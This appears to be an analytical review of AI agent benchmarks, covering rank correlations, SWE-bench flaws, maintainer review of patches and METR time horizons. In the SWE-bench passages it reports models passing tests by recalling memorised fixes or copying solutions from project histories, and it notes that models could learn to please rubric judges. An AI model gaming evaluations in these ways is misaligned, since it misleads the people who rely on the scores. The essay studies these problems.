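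| Half the spread | 0.54 | 68% |
| A quarter | 0.31 | 60% |
| A tenth | 0.13 | 54% |

If the MMLU scores of Qin and colleagues' six models were spread a tenth as widely as those of all models, we would expect a correlation of about 0.13. A random sample of six would then show a negative correlation about four times in ten. So the correlation can be low or even negative among a few strong models and still be high across all models.

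The low correlations are still the relevant ones for someone choosing among those six models. The formula also assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the scatter around it is equally large at every level. That assumption fails on a saturated test, where all the best models score close to the maximum and the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

### From one agent benchmark to another

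Correlations between agent benchmarks vary widely too. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites Exgentic, an analysis by Bandel and colleagues that found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. At 0.85, whichever of two agents scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on the other about four times in five. At 0.32, this falls to about three times in five. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agents suit particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly.

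A competition gives a more direct test, because the organisers can run the same entries on tasks the entrants could not prepare for. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition about maintaining industrial equipment, such as the chillers that cool large buildings. (Dhaval Patel of IBM is the first author of both papers.) A typical task was to list the faults that a chiller's temperature sensors could detect.

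The competition had two tracks. In the planning track, teams improved the instructions for dividing a job among four specialised agents. In the execution track, the plan was fixed, and teams improved the software that carried it out. During the competition, teams saw their scores on 11 tasks but not the tasks themselves. Afterwards, the organisers ran each team's best entry on 11 new tasks. Although 149 teams registered, far fewer produced a working entry.

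| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Mean score during the competition | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Mean score on the new tasks | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The planning entries stayed in much the same order, but their scores fell by an average of 11 points. The average for the execution entries stayed the same, but their ranking changed. The leading execution entry fell from eight tasks out of 11 to five, and two others rose from five to seven.

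Patel and colleagues conclude from the execution result that public scores gave no information about performance on the new tasks. But in a later position paper, they call the result only suggestive and give a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.64 to 0.45. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate positive correlation as well as a negative one.

Every entry used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B, so even a firmly established correlation of zero would reveal little about choosing between models. The execution entries also shared the same plans and specialised agents. Teams competed only on the code around the model, and the best execution entries mainly added ways to catch and repair bad intermediate answers. This is an extreme case of range restriction, so the competition can't show whether an entry with a much better model would have stayed ahead.

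Eleven tasks are also very few. Suppose one entry would succeed on 60% of all such tasks and another on 50%. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the better entry would score higher only about 60% of the time. They would tie about 15% of the time, and the worse entry would score higher the rest of the time. Most entries are separated by one or two tasks, so chance alone could reorder much of the ranking.

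Chance may also explain part of the drop in planning scores. Teams could submit up to 50 times, and the organisers chose each team's best-scoring submission for the final test. The best of many noisy results is usually a lucky one, so we should expect a lower score on the next attempt even if the new tasks are no harder. We should also expect the top score on a leaderboard to fall on a retest for the same reason.

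The new tasks probably did not demand very different skills. The ones Patel and colleagues list still concern chillers, often the same ones, although they describe the tasks as coming from unseen classes of equipment. For example, a request for data about Chiller 6 became a request for data about Chiller 3. The competition is therefore better evidence of how unreliable small tests are than of what happens when the environment changes.

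The overall ranking also depended on the scoring formula. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights for the tracks and for a measure of how closely answers matched in meaning, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. A ranking that changes with the weights is a poor basis for choosing between close competitors, even when the tasks stay the same.

### Why order is often more stable than level

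Li and colleagues also ran the same agent tasks in two set-ups. In the specialised set-up, an agent had only the tools for the relevant kind of task. In the general one, it had the tools for every kind of task and had to work out which it needed. The general set-up is closer to ordinary use, because people don't usually sort their requests by type of task.

The ten models' average score fell from 43.3% to 35.0%. Some models lost about 3 points and others about 14, so no single correction would have predicted all the new scores. The models' order changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two set-ups. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took the first three places in both.

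*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) also reports that rankings are more stable than absolute scores when the task or harness changes. The order changes only if some agents' scores drop more than others', by enough to overcome the gaps between them, so rankings are least stable among agents with similar scores.

An overall ranking can also hide large changes within one domain. When the models received all the tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the long-document reasoning tasks fell from 61% to 24%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 32% to 36%, putting Claude ahead.

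Having irrelevant tools available seems to do more harm than the extra text describing them. In the general set-up, about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool calls on a customer-service benchmark went to tools meant for other kinds of task. When Li and colleagues shortened the list of tools from 42,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 24,000, the model's score on the tool-use tasks barely changed. A narrow benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can ignore tools it doesn't need.

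A broader environment can also raise scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 16% to 23% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In one case that Li and colleagues studied, an agent looking for details of an AI model used a tool that searched a model library directly and found details that repeated web searches had missed. Restricting the tools had made some agents look less capable than they were.

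Larger changes can cut scores in half. The position paper by Patel and colleagues summarises controlled trials on PHMForge, a set of 99 tasks about predicting equipment failures. The best agent completed about 81% of the tasks.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vague requests, as an operator might phrase them | 80.6% | 48.6% |
| Electric motors instead of bearings | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| No specialised tools | 80.8% | 25% |

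Each comparison isolates one difference between a test and a workplace, and each difference has a large enough effect to ruin a forecast of an agent's success rate. The comparisons don't show whether agents would keep the same rank, because a drop in one agent's score doesn't show whether its rivals' scores would have dropped as far. A company could use a benchmark to draw up a shortlist, but it would have to try an agent in its own workplace to find out how often the agent will succeed with the company's equipment and employees' requests.

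### Ranking agents by how well their results transfer

Patel and colleagues propose changing what leaderboards reward. They argue that a leaderboard should rank agents partly by how well their results hold up on other tasks, since this is what matters to someone who wants to use them. They suggest three kinds of shift:

- **Held-out tasks.** Split a benchmark at random, rank the agents on one part and see whether the ranking holds on the other. This is the mildest shift, so passing means little, but failing is a serious warning.
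- **A different subset.** Rank the agents on all but one kind of equipment and test the ranking on the kind left out, such as hydraulic pumps.
- **Altered wording.** Rephrase the request, rename the equipment, express the dates differently or add irrelevant details. An agent that can really do the task should do equally well on both versions.

They would combine the results in a single score for each agent:

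PV = α · mean score − β · variation in rank across the shifts − γ · spread of scores across tasks

An agent with a slightly lower average could then rank above one whose rank depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Patel and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ. They would choose the values that make the ranking on held-out tasks best predict the rankings under the two stronger shifts.

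They also state in advance what would count against them. If the rank correlation between original and shifted results reaches 0.85 on at least two of the three shifts, ordinary leaderboards already transfer well and the concern is unfounded. One of their other conditions is that an agent from the original top three should drop out of the top five in at least 10% of trials, because otherwise the new method would rarely change anyone's choice.

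Whether a benchmark meets the threshold depends partly on how much the tested agents vary in ability, a problem known as range restriction. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.85 across a varied group of agents would have one of only about 0.63 in a group with half the spread. The same leaderboard could therefore pass with a mixture of old and new models and fail with only this month's best ones. Small samples also make the estimates uncertain. The planning correlation of 0.69 is below the threshold, but with 20 entries its 95% interval extends to about 0.85. A fair test would need many agents, many tasks and a stated spread of ability.

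Depending on the weight γ, the formula could also give a worse agent the higher score because that agent fails more consistently. Patel and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If every task is either passed or failed, this gap is zero for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, because more than three-quarters of its results are failures. The gap is at its maximum for an agent that succeeds half the time.

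Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the method at scale. Their evidence comes from one industrial domain, much of it from unpublished student projects, and they have no data linking rankings to results in real plants, such as how often operators overrule an agent. All three shifts also replace one set of fixed tasks with another, so testing on them could show that an agent copes with new pumps and new wording, but not with a pump that fails halfway through the job.

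### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Even stable rankings don't show whether an agent can do a particular job. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method for predicting success on individual tasks. ADeLe rates each task's demands on 18 scales, including several kinds of knowledge and reasoning. A model's results on many rated tasks give a profile of its abilities on the same scales, and comparing that profile with a new task's demands gives a probability of success.

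For example, suppose a model succeeds on about half of tasks at level 4 for medical knowledge, but its success rate for planning is already down to about half at level 2. It would have a reasonable chance of answering a hard question about a rare disease that needs no planning, but would probably fail to draw up a hospital rota that needs level 4 planning and little medical knowledge. An average score of 60% on a mixed benchmark would suggest the same chance of success on both tasks. The profile can also show that two benchmarks with similar names make different demands, so success on one is little evidence about the other.

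Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. The demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than two less transparent methods, one using numerical representations of the text and the other a language model fine-tuned to make the predictions. The advantage was greatest on kinds of task and whole benchmarks that the predictor hadn't been trained on, where a forecast is most useful.

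Their evidence comes from question-and-answer tests, where the wording of a question largely determines what it requires. In a dynamic environment, the requirements can change after the work has begun. Ordering stock may seem to need only simple arithmetic, but if the supplier cancels, it requires negotiation and replanning. Open-ended tasks pose a more basic problem, because someone has to know what a job involves before they can rate it. A company could rate what its completed projects turned out to require, then use the range of those ratings to estimate how often an agent would face work beyond its abilities.

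## Why tasks that can be graded automatically are mastered early

A benchmark needs tasks that someone can specify precisely and a program can score. Developers need the same kind of task to train a model by reinforcement learning, because the score can serve as the reward. Benchmarks therefore tend to consist of the tasks on which models are easiest to improve, so their scores may rise faster than performance on other work.

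### From score to training signal

A coding benchmark can pair a bug report from a real software project with tests that fail until the bug is fixed. An evaluator can give an agent the report, run the tests on its repair, and record a pass or a fail. A developer can use the same report and tests for training, by having the agent attempt the repair many times and adjusting the model to behave more as it did in the attempts that passed. A benchmark of this kind therefore also shows developers how to design training tasks.

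Developers have good reasons to train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, describes benchmarks as central to how companies release and market models. If developers train mostly on such tasks, performance will rise fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure. As Kapoor and colleagues write, "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for." They point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running agent benchmarks, is also a training platform. Even if a benchmark's creators keep some tasks secret, a model may have been trained on very similar ones.

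The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the ease of checking the result. He lists five conditions that make training easy:

1. Everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A grader can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
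5. The grader can rank several solutions to the same problem, and not just pass or fail them.

A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check, whereas a claim that a new diet is healthy is quick to make but takes years to check. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. For example, reading code to see whether it works is slow, but once someone has written good tests, a program can grade any number of attempts.

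A training run by Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, illustrates why speed and ranking matter. They work at Surge AI, which built the 1,700 coding tasks they used. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, and the training method compared the scores within each group of eight. The 108 rounds produced about 13,800 attempts. If each took 20 minutes to grade, one expert would have needed more than two years of full-time work to grade them all.

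If the grader recorded only pass or fail, the model would learn nothing from a group in which all eight attempts failed. The chance of all eight failing is 43% (0.9⁸) for a task that the model solves one time in ten, and 66% for a task that it solves one time in twenty. Mehta and colleagues therefore gave partial credit, so an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25. An attempt to change an existing program scored zero if it broke anything that had worked before.

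Wei supports his law by pointing out that most benchmarks in the field's history have been easy to check and that AI has gone on to solve them. But he notes that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets all the conditions except the last. The record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, so we can't use it to tell how much slower progress on them has been.

### Leaked answers, practice and broader improvement

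A model's score on a coding benchmark might rise from 50% to 70% between two versions because the new version was trained on the answers, was trained on similar tasks, or became better at a wide range of work. The benchmark score would be the same, but results on other tasks would differ depending on the cause.

| Cause of the higher score | New tasks of the same kind | Other kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
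| Leaked answers | No gain | No gain |
| Practice on similar tasks | Gain | Little or no gain |
| Broader improvement | Gain | Gain |

An actual rise in benchmark scores usually comes from a mixture of leaked answers, practice on similar tasks, and broader improvement. Testing on new tasks in the same format can expose leaked answers, but only testing on a different kind of work can distinguish practice from broader improvement.

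### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from issues (bug reports and change requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix. Its change to the code, called a patch, must pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the requested behaviour and one for existing functions that should still work.

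Many of the tests were unfair. One required a warning message with exact wording, although the issue never asked for a warning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks and rejected 68% of them. A serious complaint from any one of three reviewers was enough to reject a task. OpenAI kept 500. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the unfair tests had understated the model's ability. OpenAI warned even then that the tasks were probably in models' training data, because the projects are public.

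By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

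The 59.4% error rate applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set if all the others were sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If no model could pass those 82 problems without already knowing the answers, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

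A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

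These transcripts show that answers had leaked, but they don't show how much of each model's score depended on memory. OpenAI still concluded that further gains increasingly reflected the models' exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). A comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

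A model can score 80% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some flaws make a task easier. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Agents can also look up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

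According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, and that its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to past changes and restricted the web. On these figures, the model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 percentage points without them. Retrieval had therefore inflated the score, but the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. It may have remembered some of those answers from training.

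### Would maintainers accept the code?

Even a fair set of tests checks only part of what makes a patch acceptable. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, also want readable code, documentation and new tests. METR has compared automatic scores with human judgement in two studies.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR staff read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project.

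| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the main function worked but little evidence about anything else, although four attempts are too few for a firm conclusion. The reviewers estimated that the passing attempts needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, which suggests that the agent had done a useful part of the job. METR cautions that both projects have unusually high standards and that it used a basic agent.

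METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches from five models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

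After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their average test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches, which gives the 68% figure a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

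Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, breaking other code, or failing to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had nearly the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it had still made progress, because many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

METR also calculated each model's time horizon, its measure of task length, at a 50% success rate.

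| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. But there is a large gap between results graded by tests and those graded by maintainers, and GPT-5 drops from second place under test grading to a tie for last under maintainer grading. The evidence that the two measures improve at different rates is weaker. Maintainer acceptance rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

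The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current ones may do better. The study also can't show that training on automatic tests caused the gap, because a model with no such training might write untidy code too if nobody told it the project's standards.

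### Training on work that tests cannot grade

If easy grading explains early mastery, better graders should widen the range of tasks models can master. METR suggested that the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be a lasting barrier if language models can judge qualities such as clear documentation well enough to supply a training signal. Developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the documentation explains every option", and have a model score each answer against it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that rubric scores are increasingly used as rewards for open-ended writing. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) instead builds rewards for open-ended text from reference answers.

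A rubric makes checking fast and repeatable, but a model could learn to satisfy the criteria, or please the judge, without doing better work. Someone also has to write the criteria, which is difficult in an open-ended job where nobody knows in advance what a good result would include.

Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to such work, so that models don't need direct training on it. Mehta and colleagues found broad transfer within coding. After training, their model, Kimi K2.7 Code, improved on all six outside benchmarks, including two run with unfamiliar harnesses. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add larger new features. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks involve building complete systems over several hours, its successes rose from one in 20 to five in 20, too few to be strong evidence on their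 own.

Surge AI collected the training tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out, and the team found no overlap between those tasks and any of the six, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the results. In the pairs of attempts that the team compared, the trained model was better at covering the whole specification and checking its own work. These habits would be useful in many jobs, but all six benchmarks use coding or command-line tasks with fixed requirements, so the results can't show how far the habits carry over to work that tests can't grade.

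Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training transfers to tasks whose answers a program can't check. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. One source was a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other was a reward model, which scores the whole answer based on what it has learned about human preferences. They then tested the copies on mathematics and on two chat benchmarks, in which another language model compares answers.

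| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, with checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, with the reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, with the reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checked maths answers produced 45% of the gain that chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts from many subjects, didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3% and 65.0% on the chat benchmarks. Chat training, however, produced almost all of the gain in maths that training on checked maths answers did.

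The looser reward worked nearly as well on checkable tasks and much better on chat, which is a problem for a simple reading of Wei's law. But even though people may disagree about the best answer, a reward model meets most of Wei's conditions because it is fast, can grade many answers at once and ranks them on a continuous scale.

The reward model and the language model that judged the chat benchmarks may share biases that people don't have, which would exaggerate the benefit of chat training. Most of that benefit remained on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for style, so longer or more heavily formatted answers aren't the main explanation. The evidence is also limited to small models and short chat requests. Neither chat benchmark requires a model to find out what a customer needs over several weeks, or to change its plans when those needs change.

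## How small errors add up over long tasks

Short tests can hide differences that matter a great deal in long jobs. Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
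| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 99.9% of the time would score almost the same on a test of 100 separate questions, and the weaker one would get a perfect score more than a third of the time. On a 500-step job that any single error would ruin, the weaker agent would almost always fail and the stronger one would usually succeed.

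The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake never changes and that the agent can't fix one. In practice, some agents become less accurate after a mistake, so they fail long tasks more often than the formula predicts. Others fail less often than predicted because they notice their mistakes and fix them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent that learns by imitating an expert trains on the situations the expert encounters. When it makes a mistake, it can end up in a situation the expert would never have reached, where its training is little help. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the imitator's total performance can therefore fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length.

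Suppose an imitator goes wrong on 0.1% of steps and then stays lost until the task ends. It would spend about 5 steps lost on average in a 100-step task, and about 19 in a 200-step task, because the longer task gives it twice as many chances to get lost and more time to stay lost. If it could always recover within a few steps, doubling the task's length would only double the number of steps it spent lost.

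A test on recorded data can't detect how small errors add up. A developer can show a driving model the video from a human's journey and compare the model's steering with the human's at each moment. But the next frame always shows where the human went, so the model's errors never move the car off course. In live driving, a slight drift to the left changes what the camera records next.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error on recorded data could differ greatly in how well they drove. One possible reason is that steering errors partly cancel out if they alternate between left and right, while equally large errors that always go left take the car off the road. Dauner and colleagues (2023) reported a similar mismatch for software that plans a car's path.

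Recorded tests can still be useful. Codevilla and colleagues made the correlation between test scores and driving quality significantly stronger by choosing better recordings and better measures of error. Qin and colleagues used questions about the next step in a recorded software repair. These questions also don't measure the consequences of a wrong choice, but scores on them correlated strongly with agents' results.

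Language models can also do worse after their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

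Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of each model's earlier answers were wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did on turn 100, so the length of the conversation can't be the whole explanation. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on that turn when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

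The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation of the text. Another possible reason is that the record left out the models' earlier reasoning, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Either way, this source of repeated mistakes may matter less for current reasoning models than for older models.

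### METR's time horizon

Real jobs don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced this measure, reported that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

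The current version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours of human work. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

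Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, or h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete successfully several times faster than people do. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who knew it well would be quicker. The horizon doesn't carry over directly to other work, because agents do worse on messier tasks and horizons differ greatly between fields.

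The estimates are imprecise. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human times, so METR relies on an expert's judgement of their length. In an analysis of its statistical choices, METR (2026) calculates that about 80% of such judgements are within a factor of four of the true length. METR has probably overestimated length most for the tasks with the longest recorded times, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

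No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. It added this warning in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The test was meant to track models over many years, but it can no longer reliably measure the strongest ones.

Even below 16 hours, successive doublings of the time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

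### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In its model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

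The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, AI models will reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. If horizons double every four months, the delay will be about two years.

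Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. That is close to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data.

Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. The model's 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes. Even the low end of the confidence interval for the 50% horizon gives a prediction of 35 minutes, although the measured 80% horizon is uncertain too. The table compares Ord's model with a curve of METR's type that passes through both measurements, with a β of about 0.58.

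| Human time for the task | Ord's model | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The two curves differ widely at high success rates. The 99% horizon is about 4 minutes under Ord's model and about 7 seconds under the other curve. METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore can't find out how long a task it can handle by extending a curve fitted around 50% success.

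The 80% horizon may be low because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. Within each task it fails at a constant rate, as Ord proposed. But across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 4 hours 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 28 minutes, almost the same as the measured figures. Ord noted in his paper that such a mixture would make the success rate fall more slowly on long tasks.

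The shape of METR's curve could also be responsible. The curve assumes that agents almost never fail very short tasks, so a few surprising failures there make the whole curve flatter. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change could only improve the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

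A mistake in the fitting method, which METR corrected in March 2026, had also made the curves too shallow. This lowered the 80% horizons of all models and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest ones. METR published its figures for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the correction, so they overstated the gap between the model's 50% and 80% horizons. Errors in the recorded task lengths also tend to lower 80% horizons.

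A few long tasks can have a large influence on a model's estimated time horizon. As the forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because its failures on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the curve down. METR's original set had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

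METR predicted results on unseen tasks better when it gave all models the same β, and so did Nguyen and Fithian. A shared β would make the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon the same for every model. Some of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 and Opus 4.5's 0.09 is therefore probably noise.

By 2026, Ord had changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao argues that the curves can't show this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Repeated runs are more informative. If the failure rate is constant within each task and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, agents should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as they succeed once on a two-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row should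 therefore be a quarter of the horizon for one success.

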